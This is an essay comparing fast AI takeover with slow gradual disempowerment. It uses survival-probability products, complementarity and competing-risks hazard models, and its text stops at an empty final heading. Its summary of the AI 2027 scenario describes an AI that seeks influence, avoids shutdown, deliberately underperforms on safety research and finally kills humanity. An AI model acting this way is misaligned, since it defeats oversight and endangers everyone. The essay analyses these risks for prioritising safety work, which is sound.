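# Comparing Fast and Slow AI Threats When the Slow One Matters Only if the Fast One Is Survived

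## Fast threats, slow threats and the question of order

Artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe for civilisation quickly or slowly. A fast threat is an AI catastrophe that could happen within years and reach a crisis suddenly, for instance if a system whose aims differ from its makers' takes control. A slow threat develops over a longer period, as people hand work, decisions and whole institutions to machines until they can no longer control the outcome.

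The two threats come in a rough order. After a successful takeover, nobody could benefit from earlier work on the slow threat, so that work helps only if humans survive the fast threat and can still shape what follows. They would then still have to face the slow threat. Anyone deciding where to direct a grant or a career therefore has to judge how much it counts against work on the slow threat that it may never matter.

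### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out a common argument for worry in two steps. The first is that humanity will soon build and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. The second is that some of the goals these agents would probably pursue would, if achieved, leave humanity permanently without power. Misaligned goals are linked to power because more resources and a better chance of staying in operation help with almost any goal, an old observation that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats.

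*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, presents the argument as a dated story. In March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that programs better than its best engineers. The AI speeds up research on its own successors, and by December the company has a superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Before then, training rewards a model called Agent-4 for success at hard tasks, but for honesty only where the graders can check it, so Agent-4 develops drives to expand its influence and avoid shutdown. It keeps doing useful work but deliberately underperforms on the small share of safety research that might expose it, and starts designing a successor loyal to itself. In the branch where OpenBrain keeps racing China, the US government deploys the AI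 widely and robot production takes off. Once there are enough robots, the AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone.

The forecasters behind the scenario now give somewhat later dates than the scenario did. One milestone they track is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. On this view, the fast threat is only years away.

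People disagree about how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that neither people who see a large existential danger in power-seeking AI nor people who see none can easily justify great certainty. Sceptics question how misaligned AI agents would be. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but that a slightly misaligned agent is very different from one that would disempower everybody. The argument for catastrophic risk depends on agents of the second kind, and expecting those requires a separate justification. Any calculation that starts from the odds of survival inherits this uncertainty.

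### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to revolt. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. People influence these systems directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A treasury needs taxpayers with jobs, and a firm needs staff who might quit. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Once machines do the labour and the thinking more cheaply, the dependence ends, and people's votes and purchases lose influence too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. Firms and governments that refuse to automate lose ground to those that automate, and the winners can spend their new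 wealth on shaping policy and opinion. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case cannot keep themselves alive.

The slow threat would feel like success for most of its course. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a sequence in which a financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, politicians with AI advisers win elections, and competitors copy them. Later, a company board overrules its AI's advice and the share price plummets, or officials discover they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Signs that the whole arrangement is drifting away from human interests may appear only after that.

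David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks there might be a long comfortable period. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described people living in luxury apartments, with goods and services cheaper than ever, while the machine economy around them keeps doubling. In his view, this becomes frightening when land or energy grows scarce and humans have to compete with machines for it. He compares humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had the political connections but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He concedes that he has no conclusive account of why humans wouldn't keep some small income indefinitely.

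*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if humans stay numerous and prosperous, but only when they have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating a task to a machine does not meet that test. The date to watch is therefore the one after which people can no longer regain that influence, which could come long before anyone is materially worse off.

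### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or irreversible decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions wears down society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her example of the second is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate slide into war.

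Her distinction is about causes, so it does not exactly match the distinction between fast and slow threats, which is about timing. The 2040 story takes years to prepare but ends in a sudden blackout. Gradual disempowerment does not have to end in a collapse, and the power stations may run better than ever. Both count as slow threats because the damage builds up well before the outcome is clear.

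Kasirzadeh also argues that the two kinds of risk call for different institutions. In her view, decisive risks need central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risks need many bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risk across a banking system. To the extent that she is right about the two risks needing different measures, work on one partly takes effort away from the other.

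Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to both slow scenarios. He notes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group emphasise only the feedback loops that make matters worse. People who see their position slipping may organise against it, and countries may adopt AI at very different speeds. Fear of what is coming could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. *Position* (2025), the conference version of the Kulveit paper, addresses why people would not notice and coordinate. It argues that pressure in one system spills into the others, so a state trying to protect human jobs would face companies using their growing wealth to change its policy. This explains why resistance would be hard but doesn't establish that it would fail, so Jedlička's objection remains a good reason to doubt that either scenario would unfold smoothly.

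### Two phases that overlap

Zvi Mowshowitz divides the threats into two successive phases. In phase 1, humanity has to solve alignment, fend off catastrophic misuse of AI and avoid related failures. Losing at this stage is final, so phase 2 begins only if humanity succeeds. AI is then more capable and more competitive than people in essentially every domain, and people have to find a way to keep effective control of the future. Mowshowitz thinks gradual disempowerment is what happens by default after phase 1, and he knows of no good proposal for preventing it. Others think aligned AI would help the survivors solve the problem. The case for leaving the problem to the survivors depends heavily on who is right.

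The phases are a useful simplification, but the actual timing may be less neat. The slow threat is slow compared with a takeover that could be over in months. Mowshowitz himself warns that the gradual process might take only a few years, so anyone who puts it off as a problem for the next century may have the timing wrong.

The slow threat can also begin before the fast one has passed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot use for cases of disempowerment, where deferring to the machine leaves users with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. The study rightly distinguishes this from the permanent, structural loss of influence that Kulveit's group fear, since a person can stop taking a chatbot's advice. But it does suggest how the early stages of that loss might look. People will probably compete with others who work alongside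 AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents, and the first kind of competition can happen while a takeover is still possible.

In the future Duvenaud considers single most likely, society goes some way through gradual disempowerment before an alignment failure or some much faster takeover cuts the process short. Gradual disempowerment could even make a fast takeover easier, because a misaligned system would have less left to seize if the economy already ran on AI.

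Policy can change the overlap too. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios (2026) reported in *First look* that development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The extra time is meant for solving safety problems and preparing society, but increasingly capable AI would also become established in firms and ministries during those years. Such a slowdown could make survival more likely while moving much of the slow threat into the period before anyone knows whether humanity has survived the fast one.

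### What extra effort is worth

A learner driver faces a small version of the problem. In Britain, she must pass a theory test before she can take the practical one. Suppose she has an 80 per cent chance of passing the theory test and, if she does, a 50 per cent chance of passing the practical. Her chance of getting a licence is then 40 per cent. If a licence is worth £1,000 to her, the expected value of her attempt (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) is £400.

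The 50 per cent is a conditional probability, the chance that she fails the practical test given that she takes it. Seen from today, her chance of failing it is only 40 per cent, because in a fifth of cases she never gets that far. The slow threat also has two probabilities. The conditional slow risk is the probability of the slow catastrophe given survival of the fast threat. The absolute risk is the probability seen from today, which is smaller whenever survival is in doubt. Two people can quote very different figures for the slow threat without disagreeing, if one means the conditional risk and the other means the absolute risk.

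Now suppose that one more driving lesson would raise her chance of passing the practical test from 50 to 55 per cent. That gain is the lesson's marginal value, meaning what the next unit of work adds, regardless of what earlier units achieved. If she takes the lesson before she knows her theory result, it raises her chance of a licence by four percentage points instead of five, and is worth £40 instead of £50. She could also wait for the result before taking the lesson, if an instructor would still be free in time.

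The need to survive the fast threat first may reduce the value of work on the slow one. The lesson lost a fifth of its value because the learner had a one-in-five chance of never using it. By the same reasoning, we would multiply the value of work on the slow threat by the probability of surviving the fast one. That discount would be mild for someone who thinks takeover unlikely and severe for someone who expects it.

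Funders and researchers need to compare the value of one more year of work on the slow threat with that of one more year on the fast one, which is a separate question from which threat is larger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the Kulveit paper, guesses that gradual disempowerment scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Even if that is right, the next researcher might do more good on the smaller threat if the larger one already has plenty of people working on it and the smaller one has hardly any. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, thinks research against loss of control still gets far too little investment in absolute terms, and that work on the slow threat is even more neglected in relative terms. His major caveat is that progress on the slow threat is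 far harder to make. An extra year of work is worth more when a problem is neglected and less when it is difficult, and the probability of the catastrophe is a poor guide to how neglected or difficult the problem is.

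## The survival factor and why it applies to both threats

The learner driver's extra lesson lost a fifth of its value because she might fail the theory test and never take the practical. Revising for the theory test also loses value, because she might pass it and then fail the practical. Suppose an evening studying the Highway Code would raise her chance of passing the theory test from 80 to 85 per cent. She has only a 50 per cent chance of then passing the practical, so the evening raises her chance of getting a licence by two and a half points and is worth £25, against £40 for the lesson. If the two cost the same, she should take the lesson, even though it prepares her for a test she may never take.

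Work on a fast AI threat needs the same kind of discount as the evening of revision. The discount is easy to forget because the fast threat comes first, so the value of working on it doesn't seem to depend on surviving anything else.

### The product formula

Let S1 be the chance that humanity survives the fast threat, S2 the chance that it then gets past the slow one, and W the value of a good outcome. The fast catastrophe happens with probability 1 − S1. Humanity survives it but succumbs to the slow catastrophe with probability S1 × (1 − S2), and gets past both with probability S1 × S2. If either catastrophe leaves nothing of value, only the good outcome counts, and the expected value of the future is

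V = S1 × S2 × W

Adding one percentage point to S2 while holding S1 fixed raises V by 0.01 × S1 × W. S1, the chance of surviving the fast threat, is called the survival factor because it is the discount people usually have in mind when they worry that work on the slow threat may never matter. Adding a point to S1 instead raises V by 0.01 × S2 × W, so work on the fast threat is also discounted, by the chance of surviving the slow one. Preventing a takeover saves a future that still contains the slow threat, and saving that future is worth less if it would probably end badly anyway.

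The chance of surviving both threats is the product of the two survival chances, which is the same in either order, so the order of the threats in time doesn't favour work on either one. An extra percentage point is worth more when added to the lower chance, because it is then multiplied by the higher one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 does more good than raising the 40 per cent to 80, because the first change gives a 3.6 per cent chance of surviving both (9 per cent of 40 per cent), while the second gives 3.2 per cent (4 per cent of 80 per cent).

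So pessimism about one threat is also a reason to value work on the other less. Someone who thinks takeover is almost certain should see little point in preparing for gradual disempowerment, and preventing a takeover should matter less to someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is almost certain, unless they expect the years before disempowerment to be worth a lot.

### Critch's estimates

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the odds of both threats in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He gave a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and die out as a result. He gave an additional 50 per cent chance to extinction through what he calls industrial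 dehumanization, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that humanity survives both. In this second scenario, people keep control at first but gradually cede it as automated industries form an economy that can run entirely without them. Pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict then wipes humanity out. He put most of the fast risk before 2030 and most of the slow risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

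The figures date from 2024, and Critch may think differently today. Some of the years that worried him most have already passed, so the 35 per cent would need updating even on his own reasoning. The figures are still a useful example because few people have given separate numbers for the two threats and said exactly how they combine.

On these figures S1 is 65 per cent. The conditional slow risk is 50 divided by 65, or about 77 per cent, which makes S2 about 23 per cent. Raising S1 by one point adds 0.23 points to the overall chance of survival, while raising S2 by one point adds 0.65. A point gained against the slow threat therefore adds nearly three times as much, even though that threat comes later and humanity has a one-in-three chance of never facing it.

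That result depends heavily on how bad the slow threat is. The table's top row uses Critch's estimates, and the other rows use invented ones.

| Fast risk | Conditional slow risk | Chance of getting past both | Gain from a point of S1 | Gain from a point of S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 77% | 15% | 0.23 points | 0.65 points |
| 35% | 35% | 42% | 0.65 points | 0.65 points |
| 35% | 10% | 59% | 0.90 points | 0.65 points |
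| 10% | 10% | 81% | 0.90 points | 0.90 points |

Anyone who accepts Critch's figure for the fast threat but puts the conditional slow risk below 35 per cent should think a point of S1 more valuable. Two readers' comments under Critch's essay give reasons to go that low. One pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it, and AI could help with both. The other doubted that industrial dehumanization would have time to kill anyone, because technology advanced enough to run the economy without people would probably also let somebody kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed that quick routes dominate if we only count extinctions completed within about a decade, but his 50 per cent covers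 a process that takes until mid-century.

The numbers also measure slightly different things. Critch counts only extinctions, so the chance of a takeover that leaves everyone alive but powerless would have to be subtracted from the 65 per cent.

### Discounting the slow threat twice

Critch's 50 per cent is an absolute risk, so it already accounts for the possibility that humanity does not survive long enough to face the slow threat. In reply to a reader's question, Critch explained that he wrote "additional" because the two extinctions cannot both happen, so he could add 35 and 50 to get 85. If a loss of control led to extinction through a dehumanized economy, he would count it in the 35 per cent.

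A funder who sees only the 50 per cent figure for the slow threat might multiply it by 65 per cent, because work on that threat matters only if the fast one is survived. This would discount for the fast threat twice, since the 50 per cent already accounts for the chance of surviving it. The estimated risk from the slow threat would fall to 32.5 per cent, and the estimated chance of surviving both threats would rise from 15 to 32.5 per cent. The mistake would also overstate the value of work on the fast threat. If S2 were 50 per cent, each percentage point added to S1 would add half a point to overall survival, more than twice the true figure of 0.23.

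The same error can occur when estimating the benefits of a particular project. A programme that cut Critch's absolute slow risk from 50 to 49 per cent and left the fast risk unchanged would add one percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving both threats. That figure needs no further discount. In conditional terms, the same programme raises S2 by about 1.5 points, and multiplying by the survival factor brings that back to one. Multiplying the absolute improvement by the survival factor would understate the programme's value by a third.

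The opposite mistake is easier to catch. Someone who takes the conditional 77 per cent for an absolute risk and adds it to 35 gets 112 per cent, and will probably recheck the calculation. Double discounting makes the slow threat look milder than the forecaster meant, without producing an impossible total that would reveal the error. Before using an estimate of a slow AI catastrophe, it helps to find out whether the number assumes survival, because the survival factor belongs in the calculation only if it does.

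### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

The formula so far treats the future as either good or worthless. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note about how the arrival date of advanced AI affects where effort does the most good, uses a version that allows for outcomes in between. It distinguishes work that makes an AI takeover less likely (takeover impact) from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens (trajectory impact), such as preventing a coup carried out with AI or helping societies form accurate beliefs.

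Let Pb be the chance of avoiding takeover and Kb the value of a future without takeover, both under some baseline such as doing nothing extra. Let Px and Kx be the same quantities after the best use of the available resources. For a given arrival date, the change in expected value is

ΔEV = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The term before the plus sign is takeover impact, and the term after it is trajectory impact. Expected value can be drawn as the area of a rectangle whose width is the chance of avoiding takeover and whose height is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. Work to prevent takeover widens the rectangle, adding a strip as tall as that value. Work on the trajectory makes the rectangle taller, and the strip it adds is only as wide as the chance of avoiding takeover.

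When both improve at once, there is also a small corner where the two strips meet. Forethought describes trajectory impact as the increase in value times the default chance of avoiding takeover, but its formula uses the improved chance, Px. The difference is the corner, which the formula includes in trajectory impact. With Critch's figures as a baseline and W set to 1, a large effort that raises S1 from 65 to 70 per cent and S2 from 23 to 33 per cent would have a takeover impact of 1.2 points and a trajectory impact of 7.0 points, including half a point from the corner. The corner matters little for a single funder making small changes, but it matters a good deal if the whole world makes big ones.

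P in this formula is the same as S1. K corresponds to S2 × W but covers more, since anything that makes a future without takeover worse lowers K. For example, preventing an AI-assisted coup would count as trajectory impact, even though the coup could be over in a week. Gradual disempowerment is one of several problems that lower K, so an estimate of how much good trajectory work can do doesn't necessarily apply to work on the slow threat.

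### Complementarity

Two activities are complements if doing more of one makes the other more valuable. In the product formula, a point of S2 is worth S1 × W, so improving S1 makes work on S2 more valuable, and vice versa. On Critch's figures, eliminating only the fast threat would raise the chance of getting past both from 15 to 23 per cent, a gain of 8 points. Eliminating only the slow threat would raise it to 65 per cent, a gain of 50. Eliminating both would gain 85 points, 27 more than the sum of the separate gains. People who work on takeover and people who work on disempowerment therefore make each other's work more valuable when they succeed, even though they may compete for grants.

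Health economists found the same structure in disease. Governments usually judge a programme against one disease by its effect on that disease. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argued that this can seriously underestimate the benefits when the same person faces several competing causes of death. An earlier version, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, starts from the observation that nobody can die twice. People won't spend money and effort on avoiding one cause of death if another is likely to kill them first. Removing the more pressing danger gives them more reason to protect themselves against the rest.

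Tetanus vaccination offered a way to test this. Vaccinating a pregnant woman protects her baby from tetanus after birth but doesn't directly affect the baby's weight. Prenatal care does affect birth weight, and a mother who expects her child to survive has more reason to invest in it. So if the theory is right, vaccinated mothers should have heavier babies. Mwabu (2008), in *The Production of Child Health in Kenya*, reports that Dow's group found a strong effect of this kind in household surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

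The evidence for the mechanism is indirect. Mothers who get vaccinated may be more careful, or live near better clinics. Dow's group had repeated data on the same mothers, which reduces that worry but may not remove it. Mwabu found the same association between vaccination and birth weight in Kenya, though his data did not allow him to test the explanation. He reports a referee's objection that it is inconsistent to say the vaccine has no direct effect on birth weight and then estimate a positive one. He answers that the estimate picks up the extra care that vaccinated mothers take, and that it would fall to zero if researchers could measure all of that care. This reply is coherent, but it means the extra care is an inference.

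The economist Fwu-Ranq Chang thought it plausible that different kinds of prevention are complements but objected to part of the theory. Dow's group had argued that people tend to even out their risks, because postponing one cause of death is a waste if another is about to kill them. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, shows that this argument holds only when people know when each cause would kill them. If each of two diseases is certain to kill a patient in exactly 50 years, postponing one of them to 100 years gains the patient nothing. If instead each disease has the same chance of killing the patient every year, and a patient with only one of them would live another 50 years on average, a patient with both would live another 25. Halving the yearly danger from one disease raises that average to 33 years, even though the other is as deadly as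 before.

Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, so the case with uncertain timing is the relevant one. The possibility that a takeover comes first makes work on the slow threat less valuable, but not worthless.

Chang also found that people who succeed against one danger will not always do more about the others. Prevention takes money that they could spend on enjoying life, so people who spend more on one kind may spend less on another, unless the different kinds reinforce each other strongly enough in prolonging life. The same caution applies to AI. Complementarity follows from arithmetic alone, but the tetanus result is about behaviour, and a mother has an obvious personal reason to look after a child who is now more likely to live. Governments that had just avoided a takeover might relax.

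### Large risks and small ones

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses how risks combine in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. *A critique of The Precipice* criticizes much of his method for setting priorities, but calls the mathematics very solid and says it brings out some counterintuitive results.

One of these is about the value of removing a risk. Suppose there are two independent risks of 10 and 90 per cent. The total risk is 91 per cent rather than 100, because both would strike in 9 per cent of cases. Removing the 90 per cent risk cuts the total by 81 percentage points, while removing the 10 per cent risk cuts it by one. The larger risk is therefore nine times as likely but 81 times as valuable to remove. Ord notes that this effect fades when all the risks are small. If the risks were 1 and 9 per cent, removing the larger would be worth just under ten times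 as much as removing the smaller, so the ratio of probabilities would be a good enough guide. He also suggests redoing such calculations on the assumption that the risks are fully correlated, and then fully anti-correlated, to see whether the conclusion holds.

The survival factor therefore matters more to readers who think the threats are more likely. If both threats have a probability below 10 per cent, neither discount takes away more than a tenth of the value of a point, which is usually small compared with the other uncertainties. A reader who shares Critch's outlook can't ignore the factor, because it changes the comparison between the two kinds of work almost threefold.

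This arithmetic leaves out what a point costs. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord carefully estimates how likely each risk is but hardly tries to estimate how tractable it is, although he accepts that both matter. Elga and colleagues include cost in their model through a risk's addressability, the amount by which a given investment raises the chance of surviving it. A risk deserves priority when the chance of surviving it is low relative to its addressability. On Critch's figures, the next million dollars would do more good against the slow threat unless it could buy at least 2.8 times as many points against the fast one. David Duvenaud warns that progress on gradual disempowerment is far harder to make, and the difference could easily be that large.

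### When the simple product goes wrong

The product formula treats both catastrophes as equally bad, which suits Critch's estimates because both of the catastrophes he considers end in extinction. The reference entry *Total existential risk* states explicitly that comparing risks by how much they add to the total makes sense if they differ in probability but not in severity. Gradual disempowerment may well not meet that condition. In Duvenaud's luxury-apartment scenario, people have lost control of civilisation, but many would say their lives are still worth a great deal.

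Let D be the value of a future in which the slow catastrophe has happened. Then

V = S1 × [S2 × W + (1 − S2) × D]

Adding to S2 is now worth less, because it replaces D with W instead of replacing nothing with W. Adding to S1 is worth more, because even a disempowered future has some value. If we keep Critch's probabilities but assume that disempowerment leaves people comfortable and preserves 30 per cent of the value of a good future, a percentage point added to either is worth almost the same, about 0.46 per cent of W. If disempowerment preserves more than that, work on the fast threat is worth more. Two people who agree about every probability can therefore still disagree about what to work on, because they disagree about how bad permanent comfort without control would be.

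D could also be negative. As *Total existential risk* points out, a catastrophe that creates suffering on a vast scale is much worse than one that only destroys potential. If the slow process might end that way, a point of S2 is worth more than the simple product implies, and surviving the fast threat could even be a misfortune. For the fast catastrophe, Forethought sets the value of a future after takeover at zero and assumes, for simplicity, that nobody can change that value. If an AI that took over might treat people well, preventing takeover would be worth less, and trying to improve how such an AI behaved would have some value.

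A different problem is that the simple product leaves out the years between the two threats. This is harmless if W stands for many thousands of years of civilisation, but for people who care mainly about those alive now, a decade or two is a large part of what is at stake. Critch seems to share some of this concern. In his replies to readers, he says he is most motivated to raise the 15 per cent because the other futures don't contain him, his friends and family, or anyone else.

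Suppose a woman can expect 40 more years of life once the fast threat has passed, and the slow catastrophe would arrive 15 years into them. Surviving the fast threat gives her 15 years for certain and 25 more if humanity also survives the slow one. On Critch's probabilities, a percentage point of S1 adds about 76 days to her life expectancy, and a percentage point of S2 adds about 59. This reverses the ranking from the simple product. The order of the threats matters here because only work on the fast threat protects the years between them. Her father, who has 15 years left, would gain nothing for himself from work on the slow threat.

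## Hazard-rate models of threats that arrive at different times

The woman with 40 years ahead of her cares when each catastrophe would happen, but the product formula contains no dates. To include timing, we need a hazard rate for each threat, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Chang's uncertain diseases had constant hazard rates, since each was equally likely to kill the patient in any year. Hazard rates also let us compare threats that exist at the same time, or judge a policy that shrinks one threat while prolonging the other.

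Suppose the fast threat has a hazard rate of 8 per cent a year for five years. If we treat each year as a single draw, humanity gets through a year with probability 0.92 and through all five with probability 0.92 to the fifth power, or 0.659. Monthly draws give 0.669. As the intervals shrink, the answer settles at 0.670, which is e to the power of −0.4 (e is a constant, about 2.718). The 0.4 is 8 per cent times five years. It is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the period. For any cumulative hazard H,

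chance of getting through = e^(−H)

A cumulative hazard can be greater than one because it is not a probability. A value of 0.4 means a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a value of 3 means 95 per cent. The cumulative hazards of two threats add up, so the chance of surviving both is e^(−(Hf + Hs)), where Hf is the cumulative hazard of the fast threat and Hs that of the slow one. This holds even if the threats influence each other, as long as each hazard rate is the rate among worlds where neither catastrophe has happened yet.

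### Separate windows

In the simplest case, the slow threat starts when the fast one ends. In an invented example, the fast threat has a hazard rate of 8 per cent a year from year 0 to year 5, and the slow threat has a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year from year 5 to year 35. The chance of surviving the fast threat is 67 per cent, the chance of then surviving the slow one is 55 per cent, and the chance of surviving both is 37 per cent.

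| | Fast cumulative hazard | Slow cumulative hazard | Chance of getting past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.6 | 37% |
| Fast hazard halved | 0.2 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Slow hazard halved | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50% |

Halving the slow hazard does more good than halving the fast one, even though humanity has a one-in-three chance of not surviving to face the slow one. The slow threat's yearly rate is a quarter of the fast threat's, but it lasts six times as long, so halving it removes 0.3 of cumulative hazard, while halving the fast threat removes 0.2.

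Removing the same amount from either threat's cumulative hazard raises the chance of surviving both equally. A reduction of 0.01 multiplies that chance by e^0.01, which raises it from 36.8 to 37.2 per cent if the two hazards initially total 1. When work is measured by the cumulative hazard it removes, the chance of surviving the fast threat cancels out, so work on the slow threat is not discounted relative to work on the fast one.

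Taking 0.01 off either hazard raises overall survival by 0.37 percentage points. If it comes off the slow hazard, S2 rises by 0.55 points, which is multiplied by S1 (0.67); if it comes off the fast hazard, S1 rises by 0.67 points, which is multiplied by S2 (0.55). This is consistent with the earlier result that a percentage point of S2 is worth S1 × W, while a point of S1 is worth S2 × W. A point is worth more for the more dangerous threat, but gaining it takes a larger reduction in hazard.

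The more useful unit depends on what a project does. If a new monitoring system would stop one takeover attempt in ten, it cuts the fast hazard by roughly a tenth, and the benefit depends on how large that hazard was. Critch's estimates correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.43 for the fast threat and 1.47 for the slow one. Cutting the first by a tenth would raise the chance of surviving both, 15 per cent on his estimates, by about 0.7 percentage points, and cutting the second by a tenth would raise it by about 2.4. But the same money may not buy the same fractional cut in both.

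The conclusion that removing a unit of hazard is worth the same for either threat also depends on the simple product's assumptions. Removing it from the fast threat is worth more if a disempowered future has some value or if the years between the threats matter a lot.

### Threats that run at the same time

If both hazards run together for 30 years at the same yearly rates as before, the total hazard is 10 per cent a year and the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is only 5 per cent. The fast catastrophe comes first in 76 per cent of cases and the slow one in 19 per cent. Without the fast threat, the slow catastrophe would happen in 45 per cent of cases.

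Medical statisticians call such threats competing risks, because a patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* distinguishes two measures they use. The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which patients who are still alive die of a particular cause. The cumulative incidence is the share of all patients who have died of that cause by a given date. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, an HIV study, gives the formula that connects them. The cumulative incidence is the chance of having survived everything so far multiplied by the cause-specific hazard at each moment, added up over time. The slow threat here has a constant hazard of 2 per cent a year, but fewer and fewer worlds remain exposed to it, and its cumulative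 incidence, or absolute risk, comes to 19 per cent.

Removing a cause of death on paper is a routine exercise in public health. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, sets the death rate from one cause to zero, holds the others constant and recalculates how long adults live. The same calculation for the two AI threats gives these results over 30 years:

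| | Fast catastrophe first | Slow catastrophe first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threats present | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Fast threat removed | – | 45% | 55% |
| Slow threat removed | 91% | – | 9% |

Removing the slow threat prevents the slow catastrophe in 19 of 100 worlds, but the fast catastrophe then occurs in about 15 of those 19. Removing the fast threat prevents the fast catastrophe in 76 worlds, but the slow one then occurs in 26 of them. In both cases, the threat's share of first catastrophes does not show how much good removing it would do.

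Much of this depends on letting the fast threat run for 30 years. Overlap alone changes little. If the fast threat still ends after five years, but the slow threat runs from year 0 to year 30 instead of from year 5 to year 35, the chance of surviving both stays at 37 per cent. The slow catastrophe comes first in 32 per cent of cases instead of 30, because the slow threat starts five years earlier.

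### What a record of first catastrophes would not reveal

The table is based on the assumption that removing one threat does not change the other's hazard. Epidemiologists know this assumption is doubtful. *Competing risks to breast cancer mortality in Catalonia* notes that body weight, smoking and diet affect both breast cancer and heart disease, so measures that prevent one might also reduce deaths from the other.

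Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that no amount of data on which cause struck first, and when, can test the assumption of independence. He imagined an animal exposed to several causes of death and gave it a potential survival time for each, meaning the age at which it would die if that were the only cause. An experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. A model with independent causes can reproduce any such records exactly, so a good fit is not evidence of independence.

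His example shows how large the error can be. In it, animals that would survive longer against one cause of death tend to die sooner from the other. In one setting, 37 per cent of animals would live to age 10 if only the first cause existed, but an analyst with perfect records who wrongly assumed the two causes were independent would calculate about 14 per cent.

Suppose someone had records of 100 worlds like those in the first row of the table, of which 76 fell to the fast catastrophe, 19 fell to the slow one, and five escaped both. These records would not show how many worlds would have suffered the slow catastrophe if the fast threat had not existed. The number is 19 if the 76 would all have escaped it, 95 if they would all have succumbed to it within the 30 years, and 45 if the two threats are independent. Someone working on the fast threat needs to know which is right, because the value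 of saving those 76 worlds depends on what would happen to them next.

In 1971 President Nixon declared war on cancer, but 30 years later the age-adjusted death rate from it had hardly changed, while deaths from heart disease had fallen dramatically. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, argued that the two trends might be connected, since the two diseases probably share some causes. People saved from a heart attack may be unusually likely to get cancer, which would hide progress against it.

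Honore and Lleras Muney calculated the range of trends that the data allowed without assuming independence. In an earlier version (2004), they found that the time until death from cancer had risen by about 10 per cent for white men and 20 per cent for white women, much more than previous estimates. Kim (2023) later re-examined the trends with a different method and data from a longer period and got different patterns, so the answer depends on the method even with decades of death records.

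*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which researchers can overcome Tsiatis's result by using data on characteristics that affect each subject's risks. That requires many subjects who differ in known ways, but for AI there is only one civilisation to observe, and it has not yet suffered either catastrophe. Any argument about whether the threats are independent therefore has to rest on how they work.

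### State risk and step risk

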